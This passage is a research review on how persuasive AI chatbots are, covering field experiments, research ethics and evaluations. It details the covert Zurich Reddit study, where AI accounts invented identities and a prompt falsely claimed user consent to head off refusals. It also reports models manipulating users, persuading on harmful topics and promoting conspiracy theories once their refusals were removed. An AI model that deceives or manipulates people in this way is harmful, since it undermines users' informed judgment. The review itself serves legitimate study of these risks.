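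That is a tiny effect, but online advertisements are cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. The main obstacle is scale, because a chatbot campaign would soon run out of people willing to click. The researchers concluded in 2025 that traditional persuasion was much easier to expand.

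Chen and colleagues assume in their cost estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive as campaign videos, as they found in their own experiments. In one of these experiments, the chatbots and the videos both retained more than half of their effect after five weeks. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models are more persuasive than campaign advertisements. If conversations still cost the same to obtain, persuading a voter with AI should now be cheaper than Chen and colleagues estimated.

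People may also resist once they are in the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research relies on forced exposure and leaves aside whether people see such outreach as legitimate. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Opponents in a campaign would have good reason to spread such warnings, though on this evidence nearly three-quarters of the effect would remain.

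The advertisements measured how many people accept an invitation from a stranger, but many people talk with chatbots without being invited. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics. Whoever controls one of these chatbots could slip arguments into its answers without having to buy anyone's attention.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in secret

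Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. Software randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups:

- The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing what it was doing.
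- The comparison group used the same kind of chatbot without this modification.
- The overt group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

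The stealth chatbot's failure is much more convincing because the overt conversation worked on people from the same sample. That rules out stubborn participants, an unusually divisive policy or an insensitive questionnaire as the explanation.

An effect of 0.034 is also hard to tell from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's starting and final attitudes correlated at 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. The top of that range is only a quarter of the overt effect.

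A chatbot can hide its purpose from people who have knowingly joined a study. In the petition experiments, people gave informed consent to talk with an AI, the model concealed that it was trying to get their signature, and the researchers explained the study afterwards. But participants who know that researchers are interested in the chatbot may notice sooner than ordinary users that its answers lean one way, which would make stealth persuasion look weaker than it is.

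### Were the arguments rare or weak?

The stealth chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and people mostly use chatbots for other things, such as drafting emails. The average effect of 0.034 covers everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. Dividing it by the share of people who did mention the policy gives the average effect on them.

| Share of users who discussed the policy | Implied effect on each of them (standard deviations) |
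|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

If one user in ten discussed the policy, the hidden arguments were about as persuasive as an overt conversation, and the chatbot failed only because the policy rarely came up. If every user discussed it, the arguments were only about a tenth as persuasive. In the first case, a company or government could increase its influence by having the chatbot bring up the policy itself.

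The effects of the hidden arguments also had time to fade. In the 2025 political experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If attitudes fade steadily at that rate, a hidden argument made at a random point in the eight weeks would have kept, on average, a little under half its effect by the end. The overt conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade. Under this assumption, hidden arguments as strong as the overt conversation could have reached about 20% of users and still produced an average effect of 0.034.

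The two chatbots behave alike until a user mentions the policy, so the assignment can't affect who mentions it. Comparing users who mentioned it in the stealth group with those who mentioned it in the comparison group would therefore give a fair estimate of the effect per exposed person. Comparing users who did and didn't mention it within the stealth group would be misleading, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy differ from those who ask it for recipes.

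Both explanations probably account for some of the difference. A hidden argument has to fit into an answer to the user's question, which leaves little room for the dozens of claims that make overt conversations effective. If the chatbot kept returning to the subject, the user would soon notice that it was trying to persuade them.

Hidden influence may work better on decisions that people are already making. The *Science* feature summarized by 虎嗅网 describes an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose the recommended book. If the books were otherwise equally popular, the recommendation increased that book's share by 18 percentage points. Those users were already choosing a book, had no settled view to defend and decided immediately, whereas Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot tried to reverse it. The eight-week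 result is strong evidence about hidden political persuasion by a chatbot that waits for an opportunity to persuade, but we can't extend it to shopping advice or fraud.

### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

Tadepalli argues that the effects should be visible by now, because any campaign or intelligence agency can use models that beat champion debaters in experiments. Yet Tadepalli finds no sign of large effects in the 2026 US midterm elections or in foreign influence operations.

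Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for at least an hour.

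Influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on foreign groups using ChatGPT for propaganda covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", in which participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Online, a persuader has to compete for attention with everything else on the screen. Simon likewise sees attention as the first of several bottlenecks.

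The reply rate is the most useful of this evidence because it estimates how many targeted voters would engage at all, which experiments leave out. If everyone who replied had changed their mind as readily as the people in Kalla's overt group, the average effect on the targeted voters would be 1.7% of 21 percentage points, or 0.36 points. This is optimistic, since people can agree with a candidate's policy without voting for the candidate. An effect of a third of a point would still matter in a very close race, and it would be too small for polls to detect.

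For the same reason, the polls are weak evidence that AI persuasion had no effect. Many things can cause a four-point polling error, and any of them would hide an effect ten times smaller. Most of the money also went on one-way advertisements, whereas the experiments tested conversations.

The texting campaigns are a closer match, but CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that their chatbots recorded what voters cared about and tried to change their minds in only some cases. One candidate, a West Virginia Democrat, adopted the chatbots to help voters feel listened to.

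The evidence on influence operations is limited because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and its first report dates from 2024, before most of the models in the experiments existed. Still, if AI could easily change millions of minds, there would probably be clearer evidence of it by now, so Tadepalli's case against very large effects is convincing.

### Ability without an audience

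Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, gives AI's apparent lack of real-world influence more weight than the experiments, and so rates AI below the median professional at persuasion. However, Linch's evidence that tests miss some of a model's ability suggests a higher rating.

The main example comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments like those on the forum and asked contractors to compare them with human ones. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, in the experiment behind *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Linch reports that those accounts reached the 98th percentile of users in how often they changed people's minds.

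The two percentiles measure different things, since the contractors judged the quality of arguments while forum users decided whether an argument had changed their mind. The Zurich accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the lying made the test more realistic, since anyone using AI for serious manipulation would lie too. That is reasonable if the question is how much damage a model could do, but part of the gain may come from false identities that a human liar could also have used.

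The Reddit experiment also helps reconcile the two sides. It produced large effects outside the laboratory, but people on that forum had asked to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts started with an audience. Tadepalli and Simon mainly describe a low *a*. Linch's point about hidden ability mainly concerns *E*, which could be higher than experiments suggest even if almost nobody volunteers for a political conversation.

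Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of persuasion. Linch's includes capturing attention, so under it a model that nobody listens to is a poor persuader, even if it does well once a conversation has begun.

Multiplying *a* by *E* works only if the people who accept a conversation respond to it like the people in the experiments. Those who accept might be more open-minded than paid participants, or they might want an argument. Both numbers can also vary. For example, someone who already consults an assistant every day may be willing to discuss politics with it, even if they would ignore a campaign's text message.

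Whether to use *E* or *a* × *E* depends on the threat. For a campaign that has to find its own audience, *a* × *E* is the better guide, and current evidence puts it well below the laboratory effects. A fraud victim who is replying to messages is already paying attention, and someone whose job is to read a model's output has to read it. For these people *a* is close to 1, so *E* is the number to use.

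## What do research ethics keep these experiments from testing?

Researchers can't directly measure how well an AI can defraud people without defrauding some of them, which ethics rules forbid. Instead, they estimate *E*, the effect of a conversation on the person having it, from arguments about housing policy or appeals for part of a £1 bonus. Some ethical restrictions probably lead these experiments to understate how persuasive AI could be, and others lead them to overstate it.

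### The rules, and how the studies applied them

Universities usually require an ethics board to review research on people before it begins. The board checks that participants will give informed consent, meaning they know they are in a study, know roughly what it involves and agree to take part. It also weighs the risk, which counts as minimal if taking part is about as safe as ordinary life. Researchers may mislead participants when a study couldn't work otherwise, but boards then expect a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they did and correct anything false.

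In the 2024 conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, people consented by clicking past a screen that said participation was voluntary and that other researchers might receive their data with identifying details removed. MIT's ethics board classed the study as minimal risk and exempt, which in the United States means it did not need a full review. The board also exempted the later experiments in which a model promoted conspiracy theories. In those experiments, Costello and colleagues warned people beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, did not hide that their partner was an AI, and corrected the false claims before anyone left.

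Researchers can withhold some details from people who consent to a study. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from an Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute, and everyone in their 2026 experiments consented, but the people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking with a human or AI. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites two misinformation researchers in Ireland, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who say that withholding details can be necessary because people who know they are about to see misleading information may become suspicious and behave differently. Murphy and Greene add that researchers must still tell people they are in a study, get permission to use their data and take steps to avoid harming them.

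### Telling people what the chatbot wants

How much researchers tell participants can change the result a great deal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults each chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. All of them read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what else participants saw.

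| What participants saw | Participants | Average attitude change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No further disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 494 | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference. After statistical adjustment, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1). Disclosing the aim reduced the effect by about half, or 6.8 points, compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People given this disclosure read which position the chatbot would argue for, what method it would use and that it had been instructed to conceal its goal.

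The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they were talking with an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a label would affect someone who believes they are chatting with a person. Knowing the chatbot's aim seems to have made people argue back. They reported more counterarguing and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure, so they didn't leave early.

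The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell which of the three mattered most. They also chose issues on which AI had been relatively persuasive in 2025, and the drop in points might be smaller on other issues.

A much vaguer warning also reduces persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment, on housing, and a borderline-significant 3.2 points in the second, on a range of political questions. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

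A consent form that spelled out the persuader's aim could therefore halve *H*, the effect an experiment finds, without any change in the model. The main political and petition experiments largely avoided this, because the models were told to hide their aim. The conspiracy-promotion experiments may have lost part of their effect to the warning about inaccurate information. That warning was less pointed than the one Orchinik and Rand used, and they caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, so we can only guess the size of any loss. Anyone using an experiment as an upper reference should check what its participants knew.

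### What the rules exclude or restrict

**Harmful beliefs.** Researchers who plant a false belief have to remove it, so they can't follow it for months or let it spread. Costello and colleagues did not want people to publish conspiracy theories, so they asked participants to write a mock social media post and estimate how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised belief in a conspiracy theory by more than 20 points, but they raised the share of people willing to post in its favour by only 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points. Neither increase in willingness to post was statistically significant. This suggests that measured effects on private belief overestimate effects on what people would spread, although nobody has checked this with real posts. The direction of the error is unclear for beliefs that no ethics board would let a model promote, such as support for violence.

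**Vulnerable people.** The experiments mostly recruit adults who do online surveys and can pass an attention check, which leaves out children and many people in a mental health crisis. The results probably understate the effect on the most susceptible people, but this is conjecture. The closest evidence is how much ordinary participants differ. Costello and colleagues estimated how much higher a person's belief in a conspiracy theory would be if the AI argued for it than if the AI argued against it. The difference was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users were harder. Age made no reliable difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that older people are especially easy to persuade.

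**Threats and emotional dependence.** An experiment in which a model blackmailed participants, or made them emotionally dependent on it before asking for something, would be hard to reconcile with minimal risk. Leaving these methods out probably makes measured effects on behaviour too low, since people give in to blackmail by other people. This is again conjecture, and it may not apply to opinions, because a frightened person can comply without agreeing.

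Cost and time are bigger obstacles than ethics to testing persuasion in long relationships, although an ethics board would object to a chatbot that befriended someone in order to exploit them. It is unclear whether a long relationship would make an AI more or less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and an assistant that someone has relied on for a year might have a similar advantage. But Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank during a ten-question quiz, and eight weeks of stealth persuasion had little effect on political views.

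**Large stakes.** People give away a £1 bonus more easily than their savings, so experiments with small sums probably overstate how readily people would make a large donation. In the later version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, up from 17.2 in the June version, but neither figure is much evidence about a gift of £1,000. It is less clear whether small sums also overstate susceptibility to fraud, because a victim often expects to gain money. Researchers can sometimes test persuasion about medical decisions if the persuader argues for the recommended treatment. Costello and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a chatbot for parents that was meant to increase HPV vaccination among schoolgirls. A trial of a chatbot arguing against vaccination would have little chance of approval.

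Researchers normally can't experiment on people who don't know they are in a study, but the Zurich experiment on Reddit provides some direct evidence about the kind of persuasion this rule keeps them from testing.

### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

*Can AI Change Your View?* argued that paid participants know someone is observing them and that artificial settings miss much of what happens in real conversations. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers therefore posted AI-written replies to people on r/ChangeMyView, which had almost four million users, without revealing that AI had written them. They could measure persuasion by counting "deltas", which the forum's users award to comments that change their view.

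Software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. For the personalized version, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. These two versions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third version was a GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, to match the community's style. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, a model judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment.

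| Version | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among expert users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% | 96th |
| Community style | 9% | 5% to 14% | 75th |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% | – |

Profiling users was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it made no detectable difference. The generic version did almost as well as the personalized one, which fits the small benefit of personalization in the 2025 political experiments.

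The comparison with humans has a serious weakness because the team analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it replied to, dropping every post that was later deleted. If users tended to delete posts when the replies had not impressed them, the reported rates are too high. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The three rates imply about 70 deltas, so even if none of the deleted posts had produced one, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline.

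Besides the rape victim and the trauma counsellor, the accounts' invented identities included a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for the profiling model. In them, the team falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, presumably to keep it from refusing.

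### Complaints and the university's response

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators complained to the University of Zurich and told the community on 26 April.

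Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about its effect on the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. A statement in the AI Incident Database also lists the groups the AI impersonated among those harmed.

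The team had written in its draft that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university, in April 2024 the committee reviewed a project of four studies, only one of which involved AI accounts on forums. It called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the team did not follow the platform's rules. According to the moderators, quoted by Search Engine Journal, the team also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalized ones without consulting it again.

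The university first told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator, but that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the findings important. After the public criticism, it opened an investigation and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments on them. It later told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. That explanation leaves the university's role unclear, since its committee had reviewed the plan and its ethics commission had issued the warning.

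The researchers apologized again, this time for the distress they had caused. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the dataset.

### What the covert accounts wrote

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the tactics in 1,532 of them.

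The AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma, in 43% of the comments, and referred to someone else's identity in 46%. It did at least one of these in 67%, but that figure is a poor measure of impersonation because Jaidka and Ahmed counted even a passing mention of teenagers as targeting an identity. The AI appealed to experience in almost two-thirds of the comments and cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in three-quarters. It disagreed with the user or corrected them in 93%, usually after conceding something. Its comments were more adversarial than human comments on the forum and appealed to authority more often.

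These figures describe what the accounts wrote but don't measure what persuaded readers. The archive does not record which model or version produced each comment, so nobody outside the team can check whether invented identities were more common in the versions that earned more deltas. The experiment also did not include a version in which the AI had to be honest about itself, so the effect of the false identities remains unknown.

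### Should anyone use the results?

The best argument for using the results is that they come from people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Ignoring them wouldn't undo the deception, and the researchers argued that platforms need such findings to defend themselves. The team reported that no user said they suspected its comments came from AI. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, so a real influence operation would have to evade the platform as well as its users.

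However, the people affected never agreed to contribute data. Rewarding the experiment with attention could encourage others, a reason the moderators gave for opposing publication, according to The Decoder. Critics also doubt the quality of the work. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* calls the methodology problematic, and Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious".

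The results would be of limited use to an evaluator even without the ethical objections. A delta shows that someone's view changed but not by how much, so an 18% rate can't be converted into points on an attitude scale and used as *H*. Outsiders also can't check how the team handled deleted posts, because the dataset was withdrawn. The overall effect of deception without consent remains unclear, since rates were high on a forum for opposing arguments but eight weeks of stealth persuasion had a weak effect.

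Using the archived comments is easier to defend. The AI wrote them, and Jaidka and Ahmed treated their analysis as exempt from ethics review because it contained no personally identifiable information about any human.

### Transcripts that outsiders can't read

Ethics and security also limit what researchers can share after an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data, code and 24 example conversations from the 2026 experiments, but a UK AI Security Institute policy bars them from sharing the other transcripts with third parties. They explain that the conversations often contain personal data, and that transcripts labelled with their effect on the person being persuaded could help someone train a persuasion model.

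The second reason is well founded, because the predictor used for reward-model selection in 2025 was trained on such conversations, and anyone with the same data could try to train a similar one.

Outsiders can still rerun the statistics, but they can't count the claims in the conversations again, check their accuracy or look for manipulation the original team missed. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's advantage to the number of claims it makes, and other researchers have to take that count largely on trust. Evaluators also can't use the institute's collection, one of the largest sets of the conversations they need for calibration.

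Other teams have shared more. Costello and colleagues publicly posted the conversations from their first conspiracy-promotion experiment, including those in which a model with its refusals removed argued for false theories. They also released de-identified data from the 2024 study, which outsiders needed to notice the problems that led to the study's correction. Letting vetted researchers analyse transcripts on the institute's own computers would allow much of the same checking without releasing a training set, though the current policy would have to change.

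### What researchers can do instead

**Debriefed deception** is the closest permitted substitute for real manipulation. Participants agree to take part, the model may lie to them, and the researchers correct the lies afterwards. This can show how far falsehoods move people within minutes and how well a quick correction works. To estimate how long false beliefs would last, researchers can only follow people whom an AI has persuaded of something harmless or true. They then have to assume that false beliefs fade at a similar rate, and nobody has tested that assumption.

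Experiments with **mild stakes** can show whether persuasion changes what people do, not just their answers on a scale. One donation experiment tested only a £1 bonus, but researchers could randomly vary the bonus from, say, £1 to £50. If AI's effect on the share donated shrank steadily as the bonus grew, they would have some basis for estimating the effect at larger sums, though they would still be extrapolating.

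**Observational records** cover stakes and relationships that no ethics board would let researchers create, such as actual fraud or years of conversation with one assistant. They can show that something happened and how often, but rarely what the same people would have done without the AI. OpenAI used a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView to compare its models with the forum's users. This avoided experimenting on anyone there, but it also meant that the comparison measured only raters' opinions of the arguments. Using records also raises questions about consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of the studies it covered mentioned an ethics board or something similar.

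A field experiment with permission might come closest to what the Zurich team wanted. One of the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. With their agreement and Reddit's, a team could announce that AI would write some replies over the next few months, without revealing which ones, and let users opt in. The announcement would make people more wary and, judging by Orchinik and Rand, might halve the effect. The team could estimate that loss by randomly varying how much it told each user in advance.

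## How far do evaluations without human subjects fall short of these results?

Internal evaluations don't need human subjects, so a developer can run one on every new version of a model. But hardly any of them give a score in points of attitude change, so we usually can't calculate *H* − *I*, the gap between an experimental effect and the effect that an internal evaluation implies. We can still check whether an evaluation ranks models and arguments the way people's answers do. For a few specific omissions, the experiments also show how many points an evaluator would miss.

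### What the evaluations score

OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model included a test in which contractors compared models' arguments with human arguments from r/ChangeMyView. The score measures how persuasive an argument seems to the contractors, which may differ from how much it would change the mind of someone who disagrees with it.

OpenAI also built two games in which one model tries to influence another. In MakeMePay, a model tries to persuade another to give it money. In MakeMeSay, an attacker has to get a defender to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and loses if the defender guesses it. The score is the share of games the attacker wins.

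*Persuade Me if You Can* (2026) also uses a model as the persuadee, but that model reports how much it agrees with a claim as the conversation goes on, which makes this test the closest to the human experiments. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, and both outperformed Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku by 30%.

FAR.AI's test from *It's the Thought that Counts* scores only attempts to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* gives two reasons: scoring attempts avoids exposing human subjects to persuasion on criminal topics, and the result doesn't depend on how realistically a model can simulate a change of mind.

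### A low score in a word game

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows what a developer may conclude from such a score. With a non-reasoning version of Grok 3 Mini as the defender, Grok 4.20 won 8% of its MakeMeSay games, down from 13% for Grok 4. Since MakeMeSay is a particularly simple test of manipulation, xAI reasons, a model that does badly on it is unlikely to pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. Refusals probably don't explain the low score, because xAI measured it before adding safeguards.

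Grok 4 did much better with people. It raised belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, and it changed political views in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that on average beat the champion debaters in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. We can't infer Grok 4.20's own effect from an average over six models, but the newer model is unlikely to have lost most of its predecessor's ability.

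xAI's argument works only if any model that can change people's opinions can also win the game, and there is little reason to believe that. Winning takes covert steering towards an arbitrary word, against an opponent that is trying to guess it. A model that persuades people by openly making dozens of factual claims gains nothing from that skill here. The card also gives no human score for the game, so we can't tell whether 8% would be poor for a person.

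We can't convert an 8% win rate into points on an attitude scale, so we can't calculate a shortfall for Grok. But the score doesn't justify calling a model's persuasiveness low.

### Models that try harder don't always persuade more

FAR.AI's test ranks models by how often they try to persuade, so it would be badly misleading as a ranking of ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade users on harmful topics 35% of the time, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, almost never refused. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time.

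Claude models were nevertheless the most persuasive in the experiments with people, which used ordinary policy questions and partly different versions of the models.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an automated test and an experiment with people on the same models. In the automated test, a chatbot played a user trying to make a decision, and Google measured how often Gemini used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not its instructions called for persuasion. In the experiment, which had 610 participants, both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. An experiment of that size could have missed a modest difference. Google bases its risk assessment mainly on the experiment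 with people, which seems right.

Akbulut and colleagues found the same pattern within a single model. In their public policy study, they told Gemini 3 Pro either to use manipulative techniques or to argue for a position without deceiving anyone. A model judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instructions and 8.8% under the non-manipulative ones. An evaluator who scored cues would rate the manipulative instructions more than three times as dangerous, yet both sets persuaded people about equally. In the finance and health studies, the manipulative instructions had a larger effect on at least one measure of belief.

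Belief change also varied with the type of cue. It was smaller when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and larger when it maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the persuadee's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have resorted to fear or guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

Simulated users add another error. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with models, the rate of manipulative cues rose, probably because the simulated users behaved differently in conversation from real ones. A fully automated test would therefore have overstated how often Gemini manipulates real people.

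Even Google's human results are hard to compare with those of the political experiments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the company's alert threshold. But the card doesn't give the percentage of people who changed their belief after only reading flashcards. If it was 10%, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 29% did so after talking with Gemini, a gain of 19 percentage points. If it was 20%, the ratio would mean 47%, a gain of 27 points.

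### Do simulated persuadees react like people?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, by Chen and colleagues, tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Each model played the poster and judged one reply at a time. GPT-5.5 did best, but the models were still wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

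The models also erred in different directions. Their error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about 33%. A persuader tested on Gemini would therefore look more than twice as persuasive as the same persuader tested on GLM.

Averaging over several models would probably reduce such errors only a little, because the models' judgments matched each other considerably more than they matched people's. For example, people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced material that was not in the post, while the models favored replies that stayed close to it. The models also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did. A test with simulated persuadees may therefore undervalue the new facts that seem to make AI persuasive to people.

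Predicting whether a single reply will persuade someone is hard, but an evaluator needs only averages. A simulated persuadee that often misjudges individual arguments could still rank persuaders correctly over hundreds of conversations.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* tested such rankings, with discouraging results for ordinary simulated persuadees. Five of the six persuaders were recent models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth was a script that simply repeated in every turn that the proposition was true, or that it was false. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each of three kinds of simulated persuadee:

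- an ordinary model asked to play the part
- a model whose instructions also described how the relevant beliefs depend on each other
- a purpose-built simulator, which stored those beliefs as probabilities in a Bayesian network and updated them by a fixed rule after each message.

The researchers separately compared the script with GPT-5 and measured how much a persuadee's movement depended on whether the persuader argued for or against a proposition.

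| Simulated persuadee | Rank of the script among six persuaders | Extra movement from the script compared with GPT-5 (points) | Gap between arguing for and against (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2nd | +7.6 | 15.4 |
| Model told how beliefs are connected | 1st | +9.8 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian network | 6th | −6.9 | 7.7 |

In one conversation about internet censorship, the ordinary model's belief moved by 89 points when the persuader only repeated itself and by less than one point when GPT-5 argued. The researchers didn't try the repetitive script on people, but other evidence suggests that people respond more to arguments. In the experiment on claims of fraud in the 2020 election, conversations that addressed Republicans' specific claims worked better than just telling them they were wrong.

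The Bayesian network is clearly better at ignoring repetition, but the evidence that it resembles people is thin. Its near-human score for human likeness was given by another model, GPT-5.4. The researchers also compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who started with similar beliefs. All three simulators were off by 14 to 15 points on average, about as much as one person's result differed from another's. That comparison involved 76 people and a single proposition, which is too little data to show which simulator is best.

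Errors of this kind can raise or lower a score. If a simulated persuadee is too easily persuaded, *I* will be too high and may hide a real shortfall.

### Can a judge pick out the more persuasive argument?

Model judges predict fairly well which of two arguments people will call more persuasive. In a validation study for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on controlling how models generate text, a model judge agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while two individual raters agreed with each other 56% of the time. The judge's choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred an argument, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that share.

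Those raters gave opinions about the arguments, but nobody measured whether the arguments had changed their views. A judge that matched the raters perfectly could therefore still predict attitude change poorly.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, found that how AI systems compared with human debaters depended heavily on the judging method. They staged 192 debates on British politics among 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Crowdworkers read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, and their choices ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. When software decided the winners by formal rules of argument, such as who had to concede or retract a claim, the AI systems did substantially worse and the students were competitive.

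The crowdworkers' ranking agrees better with the experiments on attitudes, in which AI also outperformed people. But once every AI system outranks every human, the ranking doesn't show whether AI is slightly or far ahead. Individual raters also disagreed a great deal, with an agreement score of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

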